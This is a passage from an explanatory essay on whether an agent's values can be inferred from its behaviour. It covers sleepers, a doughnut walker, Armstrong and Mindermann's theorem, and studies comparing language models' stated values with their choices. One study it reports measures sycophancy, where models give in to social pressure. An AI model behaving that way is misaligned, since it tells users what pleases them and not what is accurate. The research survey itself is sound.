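Two further theorems concern an observer who wants to predict what the agent would do if she discounted differently. They cover naive, sophisticated and resolute agents with noisy choices:

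- Unless the two discount functions agree at every delay up to one less than the number of situations, there is an episodic environment in which every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function and different behaviour under the second.
- If the two functions differ in how much they discount a delay of one step, the same is true in every episodic environment that satisfies a weak condition, which nearly all do.

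In both cases, the reward functions can also have different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the observed agent's discounting matches it over the relevant delays. The walker halves the value of anything one step away, so the second theorem applies to her. An observer who watched her in such an environment forever would still not learn what she would do without discounting.

Evans and colleagues could infer more about the walker's preferences because they assumed more. In their model, each restaurant has one immediate and one delayed utility, and the walker can't prefer one stretch of pavement to another. These assumptions seem reasonable for choosing where to have lunch, but the observer has to supply them rather than infer them from the data.

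A statement made in advance could also help distinguish the two walkers, who behave identically at the door. Suppose the observer asks them, when the shop is 20 steps away and the cafe 22, which meal they would prefer. If they answer sincerely and consider only the meals, the first walker says the cafe meal, which is worth 0.17 to her compared with 0.06 for the doughnut. The second says the doughnut, which is worth 0.23 compared with 0.17 for the cafe meal.

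### Agents who are still learning

The methods so far assume that the agent knows what she likes, but a new student may need a term of early and late nights to discover which bedtime suits her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone learn from rewards the observer can't see.

The analysis covers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may start badly, but her total loss f(T), compared with always taking the best action, grows more slowly than the number of choices T, so her average loss shrinks toward zero. The other learner follows the noisy-choice rule throughout, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time.

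The observer can assume that the no-regret learner's last action is best. If she always faces the same options and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following his guesses is at most 1 + f(T). If she faces several situations, he remembers her last action in each one, and the total loss is at most the number of situations plus f(T).

An observer can't infer from a no-regret learner's actions how good her other options are. For any prediction method, there is a no-regret learner for whom the observer's total error about the rewards grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The proof uses a learner who always takes the same action. If a student goes to bed at midnight every night, her rewards for midnight, 11 pm and 2 am might be 1, 0 and 0, or they might all be 1/3. She behaves the same way in both cases, so any prediction is wrong in at least one of them.

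Mistakes help him with the noisy learner. Suppose she goes to bed at midnight on 60 nights, at 11 on 30 and at 2 on 10. With α at 1, he estimates that midnight is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than 11, and that 11 is worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works if the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than √T. With probability 1 − ε, the observer's total error is then at most of the order of

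√(T log(|A|T/ε))

where |A| is the number of actions. His average error per choice therefore tends to zero. He has to know α and fix the sum of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing she does. The guarantee starts only when she has tried every action, and it weakens if some actions are very rare. A similar result holds for several situations, with more weight on those she visits often.

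| What the observer wants to learn | No-regret learner | Noisy learner with improving estimates |
|---|---|---|
| An action about as good as the best | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the true rewards imply | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible in general | Guaranteed |

*What an observer can learn from someone who is still learning, after Abdel Sadek and colleagues.*

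The conjectured total errors grow no faster than √T. When the learner always faces the same options, a weaker version of the first conjecture follows from the guarantee below it. If the observer's estimate of every action is off by at most e, the action he ranks first is at most 2e worse than the best one.

The walker who gives in at the doughnut shop every day is unlike either kind of learner. She gets a total utility of 1 instead of 4 each time, so her loss grows in proportion to the number of lunches. An observer who assumed that her last choice was best would keep recommending doughnuts. The guarantees cover mistakes that fade with experience. Some mistakes about sleep, such as students' optimism about meeting their targets in Avery and colleagues' study, don't seem to fade quickly.

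## Why a complete record of behaviour does not fix an agent's values

An observer who could predict everything the sleeper would do in any circumstances may still need the kind of assumptions that Evans and colleagues made about the walker at the doughnut shop. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the observer's task the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is easy only in the sense that nothing is left to observe, and Christiano considered it wide open.

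With such a table, the observer could imitate the sleeper perfectly. But to help her do better than she does by herself, he has to know which of her actions are mistakes. He can't learn this by predicting her actions more accurately, because a model in which her late nights are mistakes can make exactly the same predictions as one in which they are what she wants.

### Any values fit any behaviour

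Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. They describe a person as a combination of two things. Her reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. Her planner, p, turns reward functions into behaviour and contains all her biases and limitations. Her policy, π, is the complete record, which lists the action she takes in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the record if

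p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. They call the proof trivial, but the theorem means that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any values.

Suppose the record shows that she always stays up to watch an episode. Many combinations of values and planning would explain this, including the four below.

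| Reading | Value of staying up | How she chooses | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of late nights | 1 | Picks the option with the highest value | Staying up |
| Contrarian, who does the opposite of what she values | −1 | Picks the option with the lowest value | Going to bed |
| Agent with no values | 0 | Stays up whatever anything is worth | Neither |
| Lover of sleep with present bias | 5 now, −8 tomorrow | Halves tomorrow's value, then picks the highest total | Going to bed |

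*Four readings of "always stays up". Going to bed is worth 0 in all of them.*

The lover of sleep has the same numbers as the present-biased student in the earlier example, so she stays up even though doing so leaves her worse off by 3 overall.

Some gaps in what an observer can infer are harmless, such as not knowing the scale of the sleeper's rewards, and he can fill others by watching her in more situations. The choice between the four readings matters because they differ on what is good for her, and more observation can't settle it because he already knows what she does in every situation.

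Someone who acts on a wrong guess, such as the flatmate with the internet switch, could do harm. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong bedtime for her could reduce her reward by as much as 2. He could limit the expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that implies he can't do better, because whatever someone in his position does, there are values for which the expected loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

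### Looking for the simplest reading

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this rule eliminates the contrarian and the agent with no values, as most people would probably expect. They measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity.

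They start with the simplest reading that fits the record, whatever it may be. A program that produces its planner and reward function can also apply one to the other, which gives the sleeper's policy. A few more lines of code then produce any of these:

- *The lover of late nights*: give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and choose the highest reward.
- *The contrarian*: change the sign of those rewards and choose the lowest.
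- *The agent with no values*: give everything a reward of 0 and follow the policy regardless.

Each of these readings is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest one, however complicated her behaviour is. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. In one, she loves late nights and never makes a mistake. In another, she is a contrarian and always makes mistakes, and in the third she has no values to be mistaken about.

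A similar argument shows that any reading has an opposite of about the same complexity. If p and R fit the record, so do −p and −R, where the planner −p treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Reversing the reading in which she loves sleep but has present bias makes staying up worth −5 now and 8 tomorrow. She halves tomorrow's value, gets −5 + 4 = −1, and picks the lowest total, so she still stays up. But without the discount, staying up is worth 3 to her. The flatmate should leave the internet on if he accepts this reading and switch it off if he accepts the original.

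These proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible reading is the single character "0" and all the others are extremely long. The constant is small only in languages that can express the steps above briefly, as ordinary ones can, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Rohin Shah, introducing an earlier version of Armstrong's argument, adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the ways machine learning researchers keep their models simple. Armstrong and Mindermann extend it to measures that also count running time, but for the lover of late nights and the contrarian they need an extra assumption about what a planner can take as input.

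"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows only that simplicity doesn't rule out the wrong readings of an agent's behaviour. It also offers informal arguments for the conjecture that simplicity counts against the sensible reading. First, a sensible reading has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to give the size of the effect for each person. Second, people disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so a sensible reading depends on who makes the judgement as well as on how the person behaves. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to values, despite centuries of trying.

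An observer could also discard the absurd readings by hand, but Armstrong thinks too many would remain. In a discussion of the earlier version, one commenter mentions picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he considers enough to reject the idea that he does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong agrees that any particular reading is easy to exclude, but there are others, such as one in which the sleeper loves late nights on weekdays and has no values at weekends. He thinks an observer who excluded them all would end up writing the sensible reading himself.

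### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, objects that the paper doesn't show the sensible reading to be more complex than its rivals. Suppose the shortest program that generates the sleeper's behaviour works by calculating what she values and then applying her biases. The degenerate readings all contain her policy, so the shortest way to write each of them would be to write the sensible reading and add a few steps, which would make the sensible reading the simplest. It might still be very complex, but so is her behaviour. As for the failed search, physicists haven't found a complete theory either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide.

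Armstrong restates his case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour. An observer can use the sensible reading to calculate how far each of her actions falls short of the best one, but can't get this from her policy. Armstrong infers that the sensible reading must be longer than a description of her policy. Kokotajlo replies that this begs the question, because if calculating her values and biases is the shortest way to generate her behaviour, then the shortest description of her behaviour already includes them. Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture remains open.

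Kokotajlo argues that anyone could add a twist to a scientific theory and a second twist that cancels it, but a search for simple theories would find the original first. Under the usual method of converting simplicity into probability, each additional bit halves a theory's probability, so a twist that took ten bits would make the theory about a thousand times less likely. But even if he is right, the reversed reading is a problem because it is about as simple as the sensible one.

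The reversed reading of the sleeper needs no extra bits, however. "5 now, −8 tomorrow, pick the highest" becomes "−5 now, 8 tomorrow, pick the lowest", which isn't any longer. For a real person, one version might be slightly shorter than the other, but which one would depend on the programming language rather than on her.

Armstrong also rejects the comparison with physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist who believed it would still make the right predictions, so the mistake would do no harm, but the flatmate's mistake would, because he acts on what he thinks the sleeper values.

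Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity is not enough to identify an agent's values. One of his examples is a person who seems to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously. It is simpler to suppose that he wants other people to think he cares than that he cares but has several biases that get in the way. Likewise, the explanation that she says "sleep" because it sounds responsible may be simpler than one that involves present bias and naive forecasts. Choosing the simplest explanation might therefore mean rejecting what she says she values.

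### What her words add

So far, the record contains only what the sleeper does at bedtime. Asking her would not settle the matter, because saying "I value sleep" is one more action, and the theorem applies to the longer record too. Only the lover of sleep would mean this answer, but the others would also give it. The lover of late nights also likes giving that answer, the contrarian gives it because she dislikes doing so, and the agent with no values just produces the words.

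A person's statement about her values helps an observer only if the observer assumes that such statements track what people value. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* uses the term "normative assumption" for any assumption that distinguishes between interpretations that predict the same behaviour. The observer can't derive such an assumption from the record of behaviour, because the record fits all of those interpretations.

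One such assumption is that people's statements of regret are accurate. If they are, the students in Avery and colleagues' study who regretted their late nights had made mistakes. An observer who rejects the assumption can say that the students like to express regret, much as Caplan says of alcoholics.

Armstrong thinks an observer shouldn't trust everything people say, because people lie and have biases. Collecting examples of lies doesn't solve the problem if the observer has to ask people which statements are lies. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), like Shah and colleagues, proposes learning from cases where the values are already known, but someone still has to decide what those values are.

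Armstrong suggests inferring people's values from signs of lying. People who claim values they don't have often hesitate or grimace, just as they do when they lie about facts. He thinks this is because everyone has a mental model of their own values, and its contents feel like facts to them. An AI system could therefore learn to detect lies about facts and then use the same signs to assess what people say about their values. This requires the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

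The method might reveal that the sleeper was only being polite, but it can't detect sincere mistakes. Huckleberry Finn would pass the test when he says he ought to turn Jim in. So would someone who sincerely believes she loves animals but doesn't notice how she treats them.

### Bets that expose mistakes

Economists have a less ambitious assumption, which is that people prefer more money to less. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, use it to discover false beliefs. They begin with a fair coin. Someone who bets on tails and is right wins $1 with probability 0.45, and someone who bets on heads and is right wins $1 with probability 0.55. If t is how likely she thinks tails is, she should bet on tails only if

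0.45t > 0.55(1 − t), or t > 0.55.

If a woman bets on tails after six heads in a row, either she thinks tails is now more likely or she likes betting on tails after a run of heads so much that she accepts a lower chance of winning. Köszegi and Rabin find the second explanation "wacky" and conclude that she is committing the gambler's fallacy by believing that tails is due.

Identifying her mistake also makes it easier to infer what she wants. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails she asks for the reverse. She must prefer blueberries, because each time she asks for them on the side she thinks is due. An observer who assumed she had no false beliefs would have to conclude that her preference between the berries depends on the previous flips.

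Köszegi and Rabin apply the same idea to people's beliefs about their own behaviour. They imagine someone who bets that she will exercise, always watches television, and would choose in advance to commit herself to exercise. In the bedtime example, the observer could offer the sleeper a dollar, too little to change what she does, and let her choose each morning whether she will receive it for going to bed on time or for staying up. If she always chooses going to bed on time and then stays up, she never gets the dollar. Someone who preferred staying up and correctly predicted that she would do so would have collected it every night.

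The bets are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. An observer could still claim that the sleeper enjoys betting on early nights and losing. But assuming that she likes money is much safer than assuming that she likes sleep, and it leaves open which of her bedtimes is the mistake.

The method works best for people who always do the same thing. If the sleeper goes to bed on time one night in four, she may choose to receive the dollar for going to bed on time, to give herself an incentive, even though she expects to lose it on most nights. Köszegi and Rabin had no way to measure the beliefs of people like her, who probably include most real sleepers. When Avery and colleagues paid students for accurate forecasts, a student could in principle have predicted a long night's sleep as an incentive to get one.

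A mistaken forecast also doesn't show which choice was better for the person. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics and would commit herself to this if she could, but who asks for them during labour. Her later choice is right if she couldn't imagine how painful it would be, but the earlier one is right if she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan that was good for her. Similarly, the sleeper may underestimate in the morning how much she will enjoy her evening, or how impatient she will be.

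Köszegi and Rabin would look for predictions that separate the two explanations. If the sleeper has an empathy gap, like the office workers who ordered snacks in Amsterdam, her bets should depend on how she feels when she makes them. The observer could ask her to bet on some mornings when she is tired and on others when she is rested. If she bets that she won't stay up only when she is tired, but is equally likely to stay up after both kinds of morning, an empathy gap is the better explanation. A lack of self-control would not obviously make her bets depend on how tired she is when she places them.

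Even a perfectly rational person's choices don't show what is good for her without a further assumption. Köszegi and Rabin imagine someone who always chooses cake over a painful death, but who would be happier to have death imposed on her than cake. Her choices can't refute this, because she prefers cake only when she is the one choosing. In a more realistic case, someone who wants more sleep might always choose to watch another episode, but be glad if her flatmate switched off the internet without asking. Economists who infer from her choices that this would make her worse off are assuming that her ranking of the outcomes doesn't depend on who decides.

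### Which changes of mind count as inconsistent

Armstrong argues that behaviour alone does not show even whether an agent's preferences are inconsistent. In textbook accounts of irrationality, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose wastes her money on endless taxi rides. But a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends her weekends in San Jose makes the same journeys for good reasons. A commenter on *Normative assumptions* adds that someone who keeps losing money on circular trades might enjoy making them.

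Armstrong concludes that what counts as inconsistent depends on people's preferences about their own preferences. His favourite film changes with his mood. He would like more control over his moods but wouldn't want them to stop changing, so he doesn't regard the changes in his taste as errors. By the same standard, if the sleeper is happy to want sleep in the afternoon and television at night, she has a preference that varies with the time of day. If she would rather be rid of the wish for television, as Jeffrey's smoker would rather be rid of the wish to smoke, it is a bias.

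This is why tests such as the weak axiom can't show by themselves that a change of mind is a mistake. But the observer can learn about the agent's preferences over preferences only from what she says and does, so the theorem applies to them too. He still has to assume that those preferences have authority, and Watson's question about where that authority comes from has no agreed answer.

People make such assumptions all the time and often agree on them. *Normative assumptions* compares three shoppers who offer different prices for the same product because of something that has just happened. One has heard a random number, the seller has insulted or complimented another, and the third knows that the exchange will be broadcast. Armstrong calls the first shopper's behaviour a bias, the third's perfectly rational and the second's something in between, because he thinks people care about public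 humiliation but not about random numbers. Observers would probably make a similar distinction at bedtime, seeing a bias if the sleeper watches another episode because it starts automatically and a preference if she watches it because a friend wants to.

### Predicting conduct in changed circumstances

Jessica Taylor, also an AI researcher, proposes a stricter test for claims about what someone values. Such a claim should predict what the person would do in substantially different situations, for example if they had other information or expected other people to behave differently. On this view, a person's real preferences are part of a larger model of the person that can be used to predict what they would do in such situations.

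The test helps an observer who has seen only ordinary nights, because two changes in circumstances are enough to separate the lover of sleep with present bias from the other three agents. If tiredness became twice as bad, she would go to bed, because staying up would be worth 5 − 0.5 × 16 = −3 to her. The contrarian would have even more reason to stay up, and the agent with no values would carry on as before. If the observer offered in the morning to lock the television for the night, the lover of sleep would accept and the lover of late nights would refuse.

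But the theorem still applies, because a complete policy already includes what the sleeper does in changed circumstances. Suppose she goes to bed early when tiredness would do more harm, and accepts the offer to lock the television. An observer can revise the first reading to say she loves late nights on ordinary days, early nights when tiredness would do more harm, and locked televisions in the morning. He can revise the readings of her as a contrarian or an agent with no values in the same way. All three readings then predict her behaviour correctly.

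The degenerate readings only reproduce choices the observer has already seen, whereas the reading with present bias predicts both of the sleeper's new choices from the three numbers 5, −8 and 0.5. Since no real observer has a complete record, this is a good reason to prefer the reading with present bias. But its reversal predicts the new choices equally well. When tiredness is twice as bad, staying up is worth −5 + 0.5 × 16 = 3 under the reversed reading. Going to bed is worth 0, and the sleeper picks the option with the lowest value, so she goes to bed. In the morning, a late night is worth 0.5 × (−5 + 8) = 1.5 to her, so she locks the television to avoid it.

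To reject the reversed reading, the observer has to assume that people generally try to get what they value. Taylor's proposal allows this assumption, because she wants the larger model to predict behaviour, make sense of talk about preferences, and perhaps stay close to our intuitive picture of people. Requiring more than prediction is a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it.

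The observer also has to decide which changed circumstances count as evidence of what the agent wants. Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until someone else presses a switch, then keeps pressing a different button. The switch may override what the agent wants, free it to do what it wanted all along, or change what it wants. The same question arises if the sleeper goes to bed at eleven when she is sober and at two after a few glasses of wine. Her bedtime is perfectly predictable in both situations, but the observer can't tell from it whether the wine impairs her judgement or removes her inhibitions.

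The flatmate doesn't always need to know what the sleeper values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares economists' methods with those of machine learning researchers, reports that some predictions about changed circumstances hold even when the data don't fully determine the rewards. If he only wants to know whether she will go to bed when he switches off the internet, he may be able to find out without knowing her values. But he needs a normative assumption to decide whether switching it off would be good for her.

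## Language models whose choices differ from their stated values

Nobody has a complete record of what a person would do, but researchers can come closer to one for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing only the wording and starting a new conversation each time so that it has no access to its earlier answers. When a model's choices conflict with its stated values, they can therefore check how much of the conflict comes from how they worded the question.

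### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in concrete scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paired each with several scenarios. In one scenario, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else.

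Let q be the share of general answers that favour a principle, over ten paraphrases of the question, and p the share of scenarios in which the model picks the option that fits it. Gu and colleagues measured the distance between the two by the absolute difference |p − q| and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is larger when the later choices are very unlikely given the model's general answers. If a model endorses a principle 90 percent of the time and follows it in 50 percent of scenarios, the difference is 0.4 and the divergence is 0.51. If it endorses the principle 70 percent of the time and follows it in 30 percent of scenarios, the difference is still 0.4, but the divergence is 0.34.

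The average difference was 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the average divergence was 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues infer that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply, but both measures use only p and q, so neither contains any information about reasoning. The average divergence also depends on how the researchers handled zeros. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed itself completely, for which the formula gives infinity. The published figure is 2.514, so the researchers must have adjusted the zeros somehow.

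GPT-4.1 departed furthest from its principles on questions about reciprocity (0.62) and Gemini on a miscellaneous group (0.63). Gu and colleagues don't measure which changes of context have the largest effect, but they describe four that reversed GPT's choices:

- *Higher stakes.* It would swerve into one person to save five, but not into two.
- *Other people's choices.* It picked a different dating partner after reading whom others liked.
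- *A change of role.* Asked why a colleague who contributes less wants equal bonuses, it answered that he wants more money. Asked why it would want them itself in the same position, it answered that performance is hard to measure.
- *A change of gender.* It chose the more attractive partner for Peter and the richer one for Kate, and explained Kate's choice without mentioning gender.

Several of these examples are not contradictions. Someone who would sacrifice one life to save five isn't committed to sacrificing two. The general question behind the Peter and Kate scenarios was whether *people* put looks before money, so the answer was a claim about people rather than a statement of the model's own values. The different choices for Peter and Kate do suggest a stereotype, but the stereotype conflicts with a principle of treating men and women alike, which wasn't part of the question.

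### Allowing a model not to choose

Gu and colleagues had to exclude a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in *Mind the Gap*. For every pair of values from a list of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy, they asked 24 models which should take priority. The models then chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, where each action supported some of the values. The researchers ranked the values separately by statements and by choices, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

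They also varied whether a model could answer that the options were equal or that it depends.

| Statements | Choices | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

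*How the answer format changes measured agreement, after Mahajan and colleagues.*

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 to weak preferences. Even the most decisive model gave neutral answers to 48 percent of the general comparisons when it was allowed to. If a researcher forces the model to choose in those comparisons, its stated ranking will include many preferences it doesn't firmly hold, and its later choices will often appear to contradict them.

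The figures in the last row are low for a different reason. The researchers discard neutral answers before ranking the values, and many models gave so many neutral answers in the dilemmas that little was left to rank. A model that answers "it depends" both in general and in nearly every dilemma is consistent, but its correlation may be close to zero.

When a model's forced answers differ, it may therefore have two conflicting preferences or no preference at all. The format also affects comparisons between models. Across 16 models, the choices of more capable models matched their statements more closely when the statements could be neutral (a correlation of 0.58), but not when every answer was forced. Forced choices still matter where a system will have to choose, as when a self-driving car must either swerve or not, but they show what the model would do and not necessarily what it prefers.

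Reminding a model of its stated values doesn't reliably make its choices match them. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's stated ranking into its instructions, agreement often fell. Asking a model to reason first doesn't reliably help either. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that four models endorsed for a situation with those they expressed when giving advice in their own words. GPT-4o scored 0.45 for agreement when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first, while random labels would have scored about 0.30. Agreement also fell for two other models and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

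### Ten models and 47 people

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value from a set of ten that included security, achievement and benevolence. The models also completed a 40-item questionnaire, rating how well descriptions of people with various values fitted them. For comparison, 47 Americans completed the questionnaire and answered a sample of the multiple-choice questions.

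The models, five American and five Chinese, chose almost identically. The correlation between how often two models chose each value was at least 0.99 for every pair, whereas for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Questionnaire answers predicted choices poorly for both, with an average correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

These last figures are weaker evidence than they look because each correlation compares only ten values. If the ten were a random sample, a correlation of 0.32 would be compatible with a true one between about −0.4 and 0.8, and averaging over models that answer so similarly hardly narrows the range. The options may also differ in quality. In one scenario, a parent is upset that a three-year-old son will meet his father's new girlfriend. The possible actions include insisting on being consulted about all future plans and proposing a meeting about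 the parents' earlier agreement. A model might recommend the meeting because it is better advice, whatever the model values. This would help explain why the average person's choices also correlated at 0.99 with the models'.

Across five wordings of the instructions, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 percent of their average and scenario choices by 2.5 percent. Some of the gap between the stated values and the choices may therefore be noise in the questionnaire.

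In another test, Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the action that best reflected a given value, and the models were right 88.7 percent of the time. When told to act as a person who strongly holds that value, the models were less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 percent on average and 6.6 percent for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance. But a person who values achievement doesn't choose the most ambitious action in every family dispute, just as the woman who valued sleep above television still watched one episode. The researchers also report drops of up to 10 percent on questions that a model had first answered correctly. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100 percent, so random variation can only lower it.

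Later experiments found that models follow such instructions fairly well, though unevenly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) told three models what to care about and inferred their priorities from three games about shared resources and risks. The inferred priorities correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, the inferred weight on it averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

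### From imaginary choices to behaviour

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that Gu and colleagues never observed real choices, because a model that answers a question about an imaginary car faces no consequences. They count a choice only if the model must then carry it out, so they had 20 models pick tasks and do them. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The study has no stated values to compare with these choices, but it shows that the format of a choice can still affect what models pick when the tasks are real. When choosing between questions to answer, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would pick the option there about three times in four if both options were equally attractive.

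Stated preferences predict some behaviour in separate conversations. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations. These preferences closely matched the models' advice to users about where to donate, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, which is perhaps unsurprising because the two questions are so similar. In a harder test, models answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern.

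In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models write better when an outcome they prefer is at stake. They estimated utilities from seven models' choices between outcomes, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of further choices. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the entry written for a high-ranked outcome over one written for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2 percent of the time. Entries written after an appeal to work hard won 76.8 percent of their comparisons.

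The models could therefore have written better entries, but they didn't do so for the outcomes they had ranked highly. They may not have treated the sponsor as real, although entries written for harmful causes won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no cause attached. Taylor's standard is that claims about values should predict conduct in substantially different situations. By that standard, the consistent rankings Zhou and Ackerman found fail to describe what the models value.

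A model's choices, like its statements, can depend on how a question is presented. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had four models diagnose patients or defer the decision, and asked them how serious each kind of error was. The models' ratings implied their actual decisions in 24 to 58 percent of cases. Weights that the researchers estimated from the decisions matched 61 to 82 percent, though these weights had the advantage of being chosen to fit. The models deferred less when the question included their own earlier estimate of the probability of disease. The estimate added no evidence about the patient, but an observer would have inferred different preferences from the decisions.

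### Separating a preference from the format

Researchers can test whether a model's statement reflects something lasting by removing it from view before the model acts. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and then tested their behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In the same conversation, intentions and related attitudes predicted risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (here, giving in to social pressure) with an average correlation of 0.40. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. In a new conversation, the link remained for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy, where the models had probably been following their own earlier answers.

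The correlation also persisted for implicit bias, but it was negative, with models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes making more stereotyped choices. This gap can't come from the model reading its own answers, so it is better evidence of a stable disposition.

Abels and colleagues instead tested whether preferences estimated in one setting predict choices in another. In standard economic choice tasks, models without special instructions valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own. In the games, the same models gave the partner's earnings almost no weight, even though the researchers had told them exactly how the partner would play. Estimates from the choice tasks didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games, but estimates from one game helped to predict behaviour in the others. Something stable seems to guide the models' play, but it need not be a preference,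 because the estimates carried over between games also included each model's errors and habits.

A fuller test would vary the format of both the statement and the choice. Suppose two models usually say that sleep matters more than television, but usually advise a user to watch another episode at eleven at night. An observer could repeat both questions in new conversations, changing only details that shouldn't matter.

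| Format | Model A: statement / advice | Model B: statement / advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 / 30 | 90 / 30 |
| Options in reverse order | 88 / 33 | 45 / 70 |
| New wording | 92 / 28 | 60 / 55 |
| "It depends" allowed | 94 / 31 | 75 / 80 |

*Invented percentages of answers in favour of sleep, leaving out neutral ones.*

Model A's gap stays between 55 and 64 points across formats, so it is evidence about the model. Model B's 60-point gap shrinks or reverses when the format changes, which makes it evidence about the original questions instead. The observer should also check whether the results predict answers in a format he hasn't used yet, and how many answers were neutral, since percentages based on a few decisive answers mean little.

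None of these researchers combined all of these changes. The jump from 0.2 to 0.7 in Mahajan and colleagues' study suggests that format accounts for much of the gap in forced choices, while the results on implicit bias more closely resemble model A's behavior. Even model A's gap could come from a distortion common to every format, such as a tendency to give the respectable answer to any general question. The observer must also decide which details shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of two options doesn't change the options themselves, but putting a second pedestrian in the car's path does.
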